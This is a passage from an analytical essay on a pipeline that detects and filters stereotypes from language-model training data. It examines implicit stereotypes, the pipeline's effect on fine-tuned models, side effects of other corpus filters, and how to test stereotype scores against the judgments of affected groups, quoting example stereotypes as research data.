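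To help annotators decide, they drew up thirteen criteria for implicitness, including irony, metaphor, rhetorical questions and calls for action. The table sorts some of their examples, in English translation, by what the reader has to supply.

| The reader supplies ... | Example | What the indicators lack |
|---|---|---|
| the group | "They will have their little allowance without working." | A label that names immigrants |
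| the claim | "The immigrants and their customs." | A trait or behaviour |
| the group and the comparison | "We are little lambs in the hands of throat cutters." | A literal label and a literal claim |
| the opposite meaning | "Quality immigrants." | Any sign that the praise is an insult |
| the belief behind a demand | "Migrants out now!!!!" | Any description of migrants |
| the step from one person to the group | "And of course, this immigrant will spend two years in jail ..." | A reference to the whole group |

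The last example shows how a remark about one person can rely on a stereotype. The commenter then predicts that the man will soon be back on the streets with nationality papers and benefits. "Of course" suggests that he is typical, but an indicator scheme is designed to lower the score when a remark describes one individual or a specific course of events.

Schmeisser-Nieto and colleagues also list three signs of an explicit stereotype: a description of the form "X are Y", abusive words for the group, and wording that presents an action as habitual. The Fraunhofer indicators capture much the same features through enduring characteristics, abstract predicates and the connotation of the label. They were therefore not designed to detect most of the stereotypes in these comments.

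More context would correct some of these errors. If the previous comment is about immigrants, "They will have their little allowance without working" is nearly as direct as an explicit stereotype. Görge and colleagues give Qwen the preceding sentence in the first step, but their worked examples for Llama contain only the sentence itself, so Llama's input may not show who "they" are. Adding the preceding sentence to that input would be an easy improvement.

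The model would have to write out the unstated belief behind irony and demands before anyone could score it. Damo and colleagues already did this for another purpose. They had a language model reduce each hateful message to an implied statement, consisting of a group, a relation and a quality, and two annotators corrected the results. But they point out that such a formula loses the scope of the generalisation, which would invalidate an indicator score. "Quality immigrants" might become "Immigrants are unskilled", and "Migrants out now" might become "Immigrants are dangerous". Both statements have a plural noun, a whole group and an abstract predicate, so both would score high because of the model's wording rather than the writer's.

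Later work on Italian confirms that implicit stereotypes are common but not always the majority. Schmeisser-Nieto, Ricci and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Stereotypes*, applied a revised version of the criteria to Twitter replies to false stories about immigrants, and to comments that teenagers wrote on two invented news articles. Implicit stereotypes made up 70% of all stereotypes in the tweets and 45% in the comments. The most common strategy by far was to say something from which the stereotype follows. For example, one user replied to a story about a murder by immigrants with "They will be out or free soon", implying that immigrants escape punishment. Remarks that generalize from an individual to a group made up 13% of the implicit cases in the tweets and 19% in the comments.

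Most annotators judged that the earlier messages were needed to understand 38% of the implicit stereotypes in the tweets and 81% of those in the comments. The share is higher for the comments because every teenager was responding to one of two articles. A detector given those comments one at a time would have been unlikely to find the implicit stereotypes in them.

The proportions are reversed in the hate speech that Damo and colleagues annotated, where 380 of the English messages contained an explicit stereotype and only 95 an implicit one. Each message in that curated collection has to make sense alone, whereas newspaper readers and Twitter users can rely on the thread above. Nobody has measured the share of implicit stereotypes in Small Heap, but it could be well below 70%, particularly in the encyclopedia articles.

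The boundary between explicit and implicit stereotypes is also uncertain. The Spanish annotators agreed on it in 86% of comparisons, but their kappa was 0.33. Schmeisser-Nieto and colleagues attribute such low kappas to categories of uneven size. Some of their criteria are also broad. They count denials such as "There are no illegal persons" as implicit expressions of a stereotype, though most people who use that slogan mean to reject the stereotype.

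### What the filter removed

Of the 555,767 sentences in Small Heap that mention a group, the first step flagged 36,681 and the score marked 15,645 for removal. Görge and colleagues also ran the whole pipeline separately for each attribute, which reveals large differences:

| Attribute | Sentences that mention a group | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | about 510,000 | about 13,400 | 2.6% |
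| Age | about 55,000 | about 1,900 | 3.4% |
| Religion | about 22,000 | about 1,700 | 7.8% |

The filter removed sentences that mention a religion at three times the rate of sentences that mention a gender. This difference could arise even if the detector applies the same standard to both, because most sentences with "he" or "she" aren't about gender, while writers seldom mention someone's religion unless it matters to the subject. But errors have more effect on sentences about religion. If the filter removed sentences about Buddhists at the average rate for religion, the corpus would lose about 29 of its 377 Buddhist words, and a few mistakes would noticeably change how it portrays Buddhists. Görge and colleagues give no figures for individual religions, although their pipeline records which group words each sentence contains.

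### Did the models become less biased?

Görge and colleagues tested whether cleaner data produce fairer models by fine-tuning three trained language models (training them further) on the version of Small Heap cleaned for gender. The models were Qwen3-0.6B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have 0.6, 1 and 8 billion parameters.

The pipeline also balances the groups by swapping words in some sentences, such as changing "he" to "she". The simple version swaps words in half of the suitable sentences. The careful version uses a language model to choose a fitting replacement and check the result. In the gender run, the simple version changed 189,667 sentences, roughly fourteen times as many as the filter removed, and the careful version changed 80,279, roughly six times as many.

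The experiment had three baselines:

- the model without any fine-tuning;
- the model fine-tuned on original sentences from Small Heap that mention gender;
- the model fine-tuned on Small Heap Neutral, an existing version with gender-neutral words and "they" in place of "he" and "she".

Earlier studies often used only the first baseline, so their results didn't separate the effect of cleaning from that of further training. The table shows the results for the largest model.

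| Test (ideal result) | No fine-tuning | Original text | Neutral text | Filter and simple swap | Filter and careful swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedditBias (0) | −4.75 | −1.16 | −1.47 | −1.41 | −1.55 |
| HONEST (low) | 0.147 | 0.124 | 0.146 | 0.117 | 0.121 |
| CrowS-Pairs (0.5) | 0.641 | 0.603 | 0.641 | 0.631 | 0.625 |
| BBQ (0) | 0.112 | 0.016 | 0.155 | 0.056 | 0.077 |

RedditBias compares the likelihood a model assigns to the same sentence about a disadvantaged group and about a majority group. HONEST counts a model's hurtful completions. CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model assigns a higher likelihood to the stereotypical sentence of a pair, and BBQ tests whether a model gives stereotyped answers when the text doesn't contain the answer.

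Scores improve on all four tests between the first column and the last, but fine-tuning on the original text, stereotypes included, gave better results than fine-tuning on the cleaned text on three of them. Across all three models, the original text came closer to the ideal in eight of twelve such comparisons. Many of the differences are small, and Görge and colleagues used a fixed random seed and report no variation between runs, so these results are not enough to conclude that cleaning made the models worse. They do show that much of the apparent gain comes from fine-tuning on text of this kind, cleaned or not.

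The clearest effect of the cleaned data appeared in a test the team designed itself. The models completed sentences such as "The nurse is a ..." and "The engineer is a ..." 2,000 times, and a program counted the male and female words. The published scores for the largest model translate into these percentages:

| Occupations | No fine-tuning | Original text | Filter and careful swap |
|---|---|---|---|
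| Stereotypically male: share of male words | 79% | 80% | 53% |
| Stereotypically female: share of female words | 71% | 60% | 74% |

Compared with training on the original text, training on the cleaned text made the model mention women much more often in male occupations, but also associate female occupations more strongly with women. Replacing male words with female ones, and never the reverse, would likely have both effects. Removing a few thousand stereotypes is unlikely to have them.

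The filter's effect on its own is unknown, because Görge and colleagues didn't train a model on text that they had filtered but not swapped. Comparing such a model with one trained after deleting the same number of sentences at random would isolate the effect. Even then, fine-tuning would be a weak test of filtering. As they note, the models had already learned stereotypes from far larger corpora, and leaving stereotypes out of 18.7 million tokens of new text does little to undo that learning. Training a small model from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text would be more informative, though more expensive.

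A better result on a bias test also wouldn't show that a model's bias was gone. In *How Far Can It Go?*, Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) examined three methods for reducing gender bias in the older models BERT and ALBERT, including word swapping. They trained a classifier to guess from a model's internal representations of words such as "nurse" and "engineer" whether each word was stereotypically female or male. A lot of gender information remained after the methods were applied, even when a standard test showed less bias, so the methods had partly hidden the bias. None of the methods consistently made later text classification fairer.

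### What other filters take out

Developers filtered training text long before anyone proposed removing explicit stereotypes, and the side effects are well known. The makers of C4, a large web corpus, removed text that contained words from a list of obscenities. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, recount that Dodge and others documented this corpus in 2021 and linked its filtering to a loss of words for vulnerable groups. In the same year, Xu and others reported that language models trained to avoid toxic output became worse at handling African American English and text that mentions minorities.

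Stranisci and Hardmeier then compared seven filters on the same text. They took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and identified the people named in them who have a Wikidata entry. They sorted these people by gender and by whether they were Western or "post-colonial", which includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table shows the share of mentions that each filter removed.

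| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| FastText hate speech classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
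| Similarity to OpenWebText | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

Four of the five filters aimed at harmful language removed women at a higher rate than men of the same origin, and the fifth, Perspective API, showed almost no difference. Part of the gap comes from pornography, since "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women these filters removed. A developer may well want to remove those sentences. Other deletions are mistakes, such as those triggered by "married to", one of the phrases that most often matched the HateBase list.

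The two similarity filters keep documents that resemble a trusted source. They removed more mentions of men but were poor at removing harmful text. About 90% of the sentences that other filters had flagged passed the filter that compares text with Wikipedia. The classifiers also differed in what they flagged. profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that FastText labeled as hate speech, so a developer who picks one classifier is also choosing which kind of harm to remove.

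These results don't apply directly to the Fraunhofer detector. None of the seven filters is designed to detect stereotypes, and Stranisci and Hardmeier counted famous names, not words such as "women" or "Muslims". But a stereotype filter is inherently more prone to removing mentions of groups. It checks only sentences that contain one, so every deletion, right or wrong, removes at least one such mention.

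### Are the false alarms acceptable?

Görge and colleagues admit that their false positive rate is high. They call the causes "currently acceptable", reasoning that removing too many sentences shouldn't prevent the pipeline from reducing stereotypes.

They are right about the quantity of text. The detector skipped sentences of more than 47 tokens, so the 15,645 deletions removed at most 735,000 tokens, or 1.5% of Small Heap. Losing that much random text would hardly affect a language model.

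However, if only 40% of the deletions were real stereotypes, as the test on age suggests, the filter would have removed about 9,400 harmless sentences, all about people in the groups it was meant to protect. The published examples suggest that these include ordinary biographical facts and complaints about racism. Removing them conflicts with the pipeline's other aim of representing groups more equally. Word swapping can make up for lost mentions of women, but for religion the careful version of this method changed only about 1,200 sentences and reduced the imbalance by 7%.

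Removing discussions of prejudice could also make a model worse at recognising stereotypes, because it would be trained on fewer examples of people objecting to them. Nobody has tested this, but Stranisci and Hardmeier cite a 2024 study by Longpre and others in which models trained on text without toxic content became worse at recognising toxicity.

Small Heap is small enough that one person could check all 15,645 deleted sentences in about 65 hours, at 15 seconds per sentence. At the same deletion rate, a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would lose about three billion sentences, too many for anyone to read. A developer could still sample a few hundred deleted sentences for each group, count the harmless ones, and turn the filter off for any group where most are harmless.

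## Does the score reflect how affected people perceive a sentence?

Görge and colleagues don't claim that it does. In the ethical statements of both papers, they write that the linguistic indicators simplify a complex issue and may not fully capture the perceptions of the people concerned. In the December paper, they add that their human labelling did not directly involve the groups that might be affected. There seems to be no published comparison of the score with those groups' judgments, so the evidence is indirect and comes from how the score is constructed and from studies of how different people rate similar material.

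The question also matters because the December paper's scoring step is meant to filter out false alarms and stereotypes "perceived by humans as weaker". Those humans are Liu and one other annotator, whose ranking supplied the weights, and the people whose labels determined the threshold. Görge and colleagues don't give the labellers' gender, age or religion, so we can't tell whether any Muslims judged the sentences about Muslims, or whether any pensioners judged those about pensioners.

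### Two sentences with the same score

In February, "Men get hungry when they work hard" and "All Black people are thugs, you shouldn't trust them" had the same value on every indicator, and both scored 0.629. The first is a truism that would bother hardly anyone, while the second calls a whole race criminal and tells the reader not to trust them.

The human ranking also places the two sentences close together. On the 0-to-1 scale that Görge and colleagues used in February, the sentence about hungry men has a human score of 0.488 and the one about thugs 0.537, a gap of about a seventh of the range that human scores normally cover. Even a score that matched this ranking perfectly would give the two sentences fairly similar values.

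The December sentiment indicator should separate this pair if negative claims carry more weight than neutral ones, though the paper doesn't report the weights. But the indicator has only three values, and "Women don't know how to drive" is negative too. It had the same values as the sentence about thugs on all the older indicators, so those two would probably still get the same score. Yet many women would find the remark about driving tiresome, while a Black reader may well find the one about thugs frightening.

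Positive stereotypes are a further difficulty because a compliment can also do harm. In *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) describe how people who see women as warm but less competent may feel protective towards them and then be less likely to promote them to leadership positions. One of their participants objected to associating women with dining tables because it "puts women in a box that says they must prepare dinner".

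By that reasoning, "Women are wonderful cooks" could bother some women more than a joke about parking. The December equation could account for this because it weights each sentiment value separately, but positive claims would get a high weight only if Liu's two annotators had ranked such sentences high. The equation would also apply that weight to every compliment, whether or not it stereotypes anyone.

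### What the wording can't tell

The score does not account for a group's history or for the power that other people have over its members. Suppose a website contains the sentence "Norwegians will steal anything". It has the same form as "Black people will steal anything" from CrowS-Pairs, so a model that codes both correctly must give them the same score. This is desirable in an audit of wording, but the two sentences can affect the people they describe differently. A Norwegian can probably laugh at the first, while a Black reader of the second may have been followed around a shop by a guard.

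The score also doesn't account for who is speaking. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) cites earlier research in which annotators were less likely to find a text in African American English offensive if they knew that it was in that dialect or that its author was probably Black. The indicator scheme codes an insulting label as negative regardless of who uses it, so a sentence in which someone uses a reclaimed slur for their own group would tend to score high.

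Knowing who the speaker is wouldn't always show how affected people perceive a sentence. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of reclaimed language in content moderation, stresses that attitudes towards such words differ within communities. Some people use a reclaimed word with pride, while others in the same group never want to hear it.

Culture affects which claims people recognise as stereotypes. Görge and colleagues, who work in Germany, took their February sentences from an American collection, and they acknowledge that these stereotypes don't represent all cultures. *AmchiBias* (2026) used GPT-4o mini to list stereotypes about local identity groups in the Indian state of Goa, with attributes such as "servile", "clannish" and "carefree". Three Goans from different regions and religious communities then judged whether each was a real Goan stereotype. At least two of the three accepted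 316 of the 370 suggestions. An accepted and a rejected stereotype would get the same indicator score if they were worded the same way. The Goans judged only the model's suggestions, so any stereotype that GPT-4o mini didn't list is missing.

A sentence-level score also can't account for repetition. A mild remark that is easy to shrug off once may become wearing when heard a hundred times. Wang and colleagues compare the emotional toll of being stereotyped to that of microaggressions, small slights that add up. The pipeline could count how often a claim occurs in a corpus, but its filter evaluates each sentence separately and keeps every copy of a remark that scores just below the threshold.

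Finally, people belong to several groups at once, but the December pipeline analyses only one sensitive attribute at a time, which Görge and colleagues list as a limitation. The problem already appears in a solved example from their February prompt, which begins "Shaniqua spent the whole day at the salon getting her weave put in" and goes on to say that she wanted to go on a date. The cliché is about Black women in particular, rather than women or Black people in general. The supplied answers describe a named individual, a concrete act on one occasion and an explanation. Judging from the weights implied by the printed scores, the sentence would score about 0.46, lower than any of the 26 published examples.

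The score also works poorly for sentences in which a member of the group describes being stereotyped. In one example from Görge and colleagues, a Black speaker recalls being told not to steal anything. The sentence scores lower because it is about an individual, but being singled out was presumably what hurt the speaker.

### Do members of a group judge text differently?

All this would matter little in practice if affected people rated sentences much as everyone else does. Most of the evidence on whether they do concerns offensive language rather than stereotypes.

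In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 social media posts. Five were anti-Black, including "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". On a scale up to 5, Black participants rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 for offensiveness on average, and white participants rated them 3.59. The difference was statistically significant but small, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found the posts.

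Participants' beliefs made a much bigger difference than their race. Sap and colleagues measured racist beliefs with a questionnaire on racial inequality and resentment of minorities. People who scored higher on it rated the anti-Black posts as less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51. Beliefs account for about 26% of the variation between raters, whereas race accounts for only one or two per cent. Some of the attitudes in the study correlate with demographic group, so the comparison doesn't fully separate beliefs from race. In a second study, with 173 participants and 571 posts, racist beliefs were again associated with lower offensiveness ratings for anti-Black posts, and race had no significant association with the ratings.

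A developer who wanted labels that reflect Black readers' views could therefore not rely on a few Black raters chosen otherwise at random. With two annotators, as in Liu's ranking, the result could depend heavily on their individual beliefs. Sap and colleagues also found a link between raters' beliefs and software scores. Perspective API, one of the tools that Görge and colleagues used for comparison, gave anti-Black posts scores that were closer to the ratings of people with more racist beliefs.

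More recent work suggests that the direction of outsiders' errors depends on the group being discussed. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders rated content about Asians as less toxic than Asians did, but rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. For content about Latinos, Mexicans and Muslims, over- and underestimates were more balanced. The paper tentatively attributes the overestimates to Americans having become especially alert to harm against some groups. No single correction would therefore turn outsiders' ratings into members' ratings, and a threshold that suits sentences about women might be too lenient for sentences about Asians.

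These studies asked about toxicity or offence, and the answers might be different for stereotypes. A study from Latin America, *Adaptive Data Collection for Latin-American Community-sourced Evaluation of Stereotypes (LACES)* (2025), is more relevant. Participants rated how common they considered various stereotypes about nationalities, including their own, with higher numbers meaning more common.

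| Stereotypes about ... | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| the participant's own nationality | 4.27 | 4.20 | 3.51 |
| other nationalities | 3.53 | 3.57 | 3.43 |

*LACES* interprets the first row as leniency towards one's own group, since people were less ready to acknowledge negative stereotypes about it than positive ones. But they rated negative stereotypes about their own group no lower than those about others (3.51 against 3.43). They were notably ready to recognise positive and neutral stereotypes about their own group, perhaps because they know these better from daily life or because they like them.

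The ratings also show why "Is this a stereotype?" and "Does this hurt?" need to be separate questions. A Colombian might rate a negative claim about Colombians as uncommon because few people around her believe it, but still be upset by reading it.

### Who reports being harmed

Wang and colleagues measured harm more directly, although with image search rather than sentences. They first asked 80 Americans which of 80 everyday objects people associate with women or with men. Only 13 objects, such as handbags for women and trucks for men, were seen as stereotyped by more than half of the people asked about them. Nobody saw a stereotype for keyboards, although earlier researchers had treated a mistaken link between men and keyboards as one. Researchers' intuitions about what counts as a stereotype can be wrong, and this is probably true for sentences too.

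In later experiments, participants rated how harmful they found mistakes by an image search program, on a scale from 0 to 9. Some mistakes reinforced a stereotype, such as finding an oven in a picture of a woman where there was none. Others violated a stereotype, such as finding an oven in a picture of a man, or were neutral, such as finding a bowl. The table shows how much more harmful participants found the mistakes that reinforced a stereotype.

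| Reinforcing mistakes compared with ... | Participants | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| neutral mistakes | 100 | +1.06 | +0.18 (not significant) |
| violating mistakes | 100 | +0.73 | −0.16 (not significant) |
| neutral mistakes | 300 | +0.67 | +0.33 |
| violating mistakes | 300 | +0.25 | −0.34 |

In the smaller experiment, the overall average for the comparison with neutral mistakes was 0.62, which does not describe either the women or the men very well. In the larger one, the difference for violating mistakes went in opposite directions for women and men, and the overall difference was close to zero. A researcher who looked only at the overall result would have concluded that it makes no difference whether a mistake reinforces or violates a stereotype.

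The effects are modest, about one point out of nine at most. In another experiment with 600 people, Wang and colleagues found no significant change in participants' beliefs, attitudes or behaviour after they saw such mistakes. They suspect that such effects build up over years and that a short experiment can't detect them. The studies covered only gender, and few participants belonged to ethnic minorities. Still, the studies are good evidence that people can agree on which associations are stereotypes but differ in how much they mind them.

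The men's reactions complicate any plan to rely on reported harm. Much of their discomfort came from errors about things people wear, such as the program wrongly detecting lipstick on a man. Wang and colleagues suggest that some men experience such errors as a threat to their masculinity, or that their discomfort reflects hostility towards transgender people, and argue that developers should give these complaints less weight. They conclude that reported harm can't be the only guide. Someone then has to make a moral judgment, which can't come from a survey, about whose reports count for more.

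### The case for scoring the form

Görge and colleagues make a reasonable case for leaving perception out of the score. They argue that human rankings reflect the annotators' cultural and social backgrounds and come without reasons. The indicator score treats sentences with the same wording alike, and anyone can look up which answers about the wording produced it. They also argue that a language model has less opportunity to introduce its own biases if it only answers questions about wording. Asking the model how a Muslim woman would feel about a sentence would produce a stereotype of her opinion.

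The score has these advantages, but it still depends on human perception. Görge and colleagues fitted the weights to Liu's ranking, so two people's judgments determined how much more a whole-group label counts than an individual one. Deciding whether a label is derogatory or a trait is negative also takes judgment. The score applies one set of perceptions consistently, but it would do so even if those perceptions were unrepresentative.

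Readers can work out from the score's equation which sentences it will confuse, whereas with a trained classifier they would have to discover the same fault by trial and error. But to find out how much the fault matters to Muslims or older people, somebody still has to ask them.

Another argument is that a group has no single perception, because its members disagree. *AmchiBias* attributes the disagreements among its three annotators to real differences between Goans of different regions and religions. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) compared how people inside and outside the community label emotions in tweets in African American Vernacular English and in general American English. Agreement was low overall, with a kappa of 0.32. Community members tended to agree with each other a little more than outsiders did, but the largest gap in kappa was only 0.07. *IYKYK* objects even to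 simple comparisons of insiders with outsiders, because they treat all insiders as if they thought alike.

People can also agree that a text contains a stereotype and disagree about what it is. *Subjectivity in Stereotypes Against Migrants in Italian* (Lo, Stranisci and colleagues, 2025) examines 1,022 Italian tweets and headlines that earlier annotators had marked as stereotypical. Five NLP researchers picked out the relevant words and wrote down the belief they saw behind them. Three of them then sorted the beliefs under headings of their own. One annotator put the belief that certain people "are nomads" under "Privileged", another put it under "Different from us", and the third put it under "Invader". The indicator scheme would record the same answers for all three readings.

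Such disagreement means no single number is correct for a whole group, but it doesn't justify leaving the group out. The women in Wang and colleagues' experiments surely differed among themselves too, yet their average was still clearly different from the men's. A researcher can report the spread along with the average.

Görge and colleagues make a stronger objection when they say that the human ranking is hard to explain. But nobody recorded why Liu's annotators chose as they did, and people's judgments are often puzzling without their reasons. Studies can address this by asking for those reasons. Wang and colleagues had participants explain their answers and sorted the reasons into types. One type was that a stereotype tells people how they ought to behave. Lo and colleagues collected 3,578 short explanations.

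The score can still be defended more narrowly, as a measure only of what Görge and colleagues call the linguistic strength of a stereotype. That is enough for research on wording. Someone who wants to know whether news sites use more generic statements about Muslims than about Christians doesn't need to know how Muslims feel about each sentence. But the defence fails when people use the score to choose which sentences to delete as "particularly strong", because a reader will take "strong" to mean more than grammatically general.

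Görge and colleagues could also combine form and perception by fitting the same equation to ratings from, say, a panel of older people and comparing the new weights with the old ones. If the weight for positive sentiment rose, it would suggest that older people mind compliments such as "sweet old ladies" more than Liu's annotators did. If the new equation fitted the ratings badly, the features of wording would be missing most of what matters to the panel.

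### How to test the score with affected people

Fleisig and colleagues argue for asking members of the group that a text is about, because they would suffer the harm and are likely to know most about it. The usual way of collecting labels gives them little influence. If 13% of the available raters are Black, as in Sap and colleagues' larger study, and a program assigns five at random to each sentence, about half of the sentences will have no Black rater and fewer than 2% will have a Black majority. A majority vote on sentences about Black people will therefore mostly record what other people think.

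A useful test of the indicator score would need panels for each group, and it might work like this:

1. Draw about 300 sentences that mention the group from the corpus. Include some that the filter would delete and some that it would keep.
2. Have ten members of the group and ten other people judge each sentence separately.
3. Ask whether the sentence expresses a stereotype, how common the belief is, and how much the sentence would bother them. Invite a short reason.
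4. Publish the answers separately for members and others, with the spread as well as the average, and compare the score with each.

The wording of the questions needs a trial run. Cignarella and Pellegrini did something similar for annotation labels, applying all the labels from earlier schemes to a set of texts with stereotypes about LGBTQIA+ people to test how clear and useful the labels were and how much they overlapped. But too much training could defeat the purpose. The three annotators for *StereoDetect* were master's students between 20 and 30, and an expert went through their trial answers with them and explained which ones were wrong. That helps when everyone has to apply one definition, but panel members who learn the right answer beforehand can no longer report how they themselves perceive a sentence.

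The analysis should look for the errors that matter most to the group. Even with an average error of 0.07, the filter could keep a set of sentences that most Muslim raters find degrading. A researcher could list the sentences that bother at least half of the group's members and report how many of those sentences score below the threshold. Ten people's answers give an imprecise estimate for any one sentence. If five object, the true share in the group could be anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters. Over 300 sentences, much of this noise averages out.

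The cost would be modest. With 20 people per sentence and 30 seconds per judgment, each group would take 50 hours of work, or 500 hours for the ten groups in the December word lists. At the rate Wang and colleagues paid, about $15 an hour, that comes to $7,500. Recruitment would cost extra, and probably a lot more for Buddhists or people over 80 than for women.

The burden on the raters is a more serious problem. The people best placed to judge the sentences are also the people they insult, and anyone who read all 300 would spend hours on claims about their own group. Limiting each person to 30 sentences would reduce the work to 15 minutes, but the researchers would have to find 100 members of every group. Raters should know in advance what they will be reading, and be able to skip a sentence or stop without losing their pay.

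Raters also give up some privacy. To set up a panel of Muslims or gay men, researchers have to ask people about their religion or sexual orientation, and detailed profiles can identify individuals even without their names. Fleisig and colleagues warn that in a country that persecutes a group, it may be unsafe for its members to identify themselves. Broad categories protect people better, but they can hide the experience of smaller groups. A panel of women and a panel of Black people might together include only a handful of Black women, who would be the best judges of the sentence about Shaniqua.

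Some methods require less information about annotators. Fleisig and colleagues trained a model to predict how offensive individual annotators would find a text. It did about as well with only their race, social media habits and view on whether toxic posts are a problem as it did with their full demographic details. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators by how often they agree with each other. Models trained on these clusters did better than models trained on majority votes or on each annotator separately. Clustering can reveal two camps without any data on annotators' identities, but it can't show whether one camp consists mainly of the people the sentences are about.

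Predicting ratings can also reduce how much raters have to read. Fleisig and colleagues' full model first predicts which group a text is about and then estimates how members of that group would rate it. On a scale from 0 to 4, its average error for the group's mean rating was 0.59, compared with 0.76 for a model given no information about the raters. That error is too large for the model to replace a panel, and the model identified exactly the right groups in only 58 of 100 texts. Fleisig and colleagues warn against tokenism and against treating a group as if it had one opinion, and they recommend using the predictions to choose the texts that most need a community's own judgment. For the indicator score, these could be the sentences that pass the filter and that members of the group are predicted to object to.
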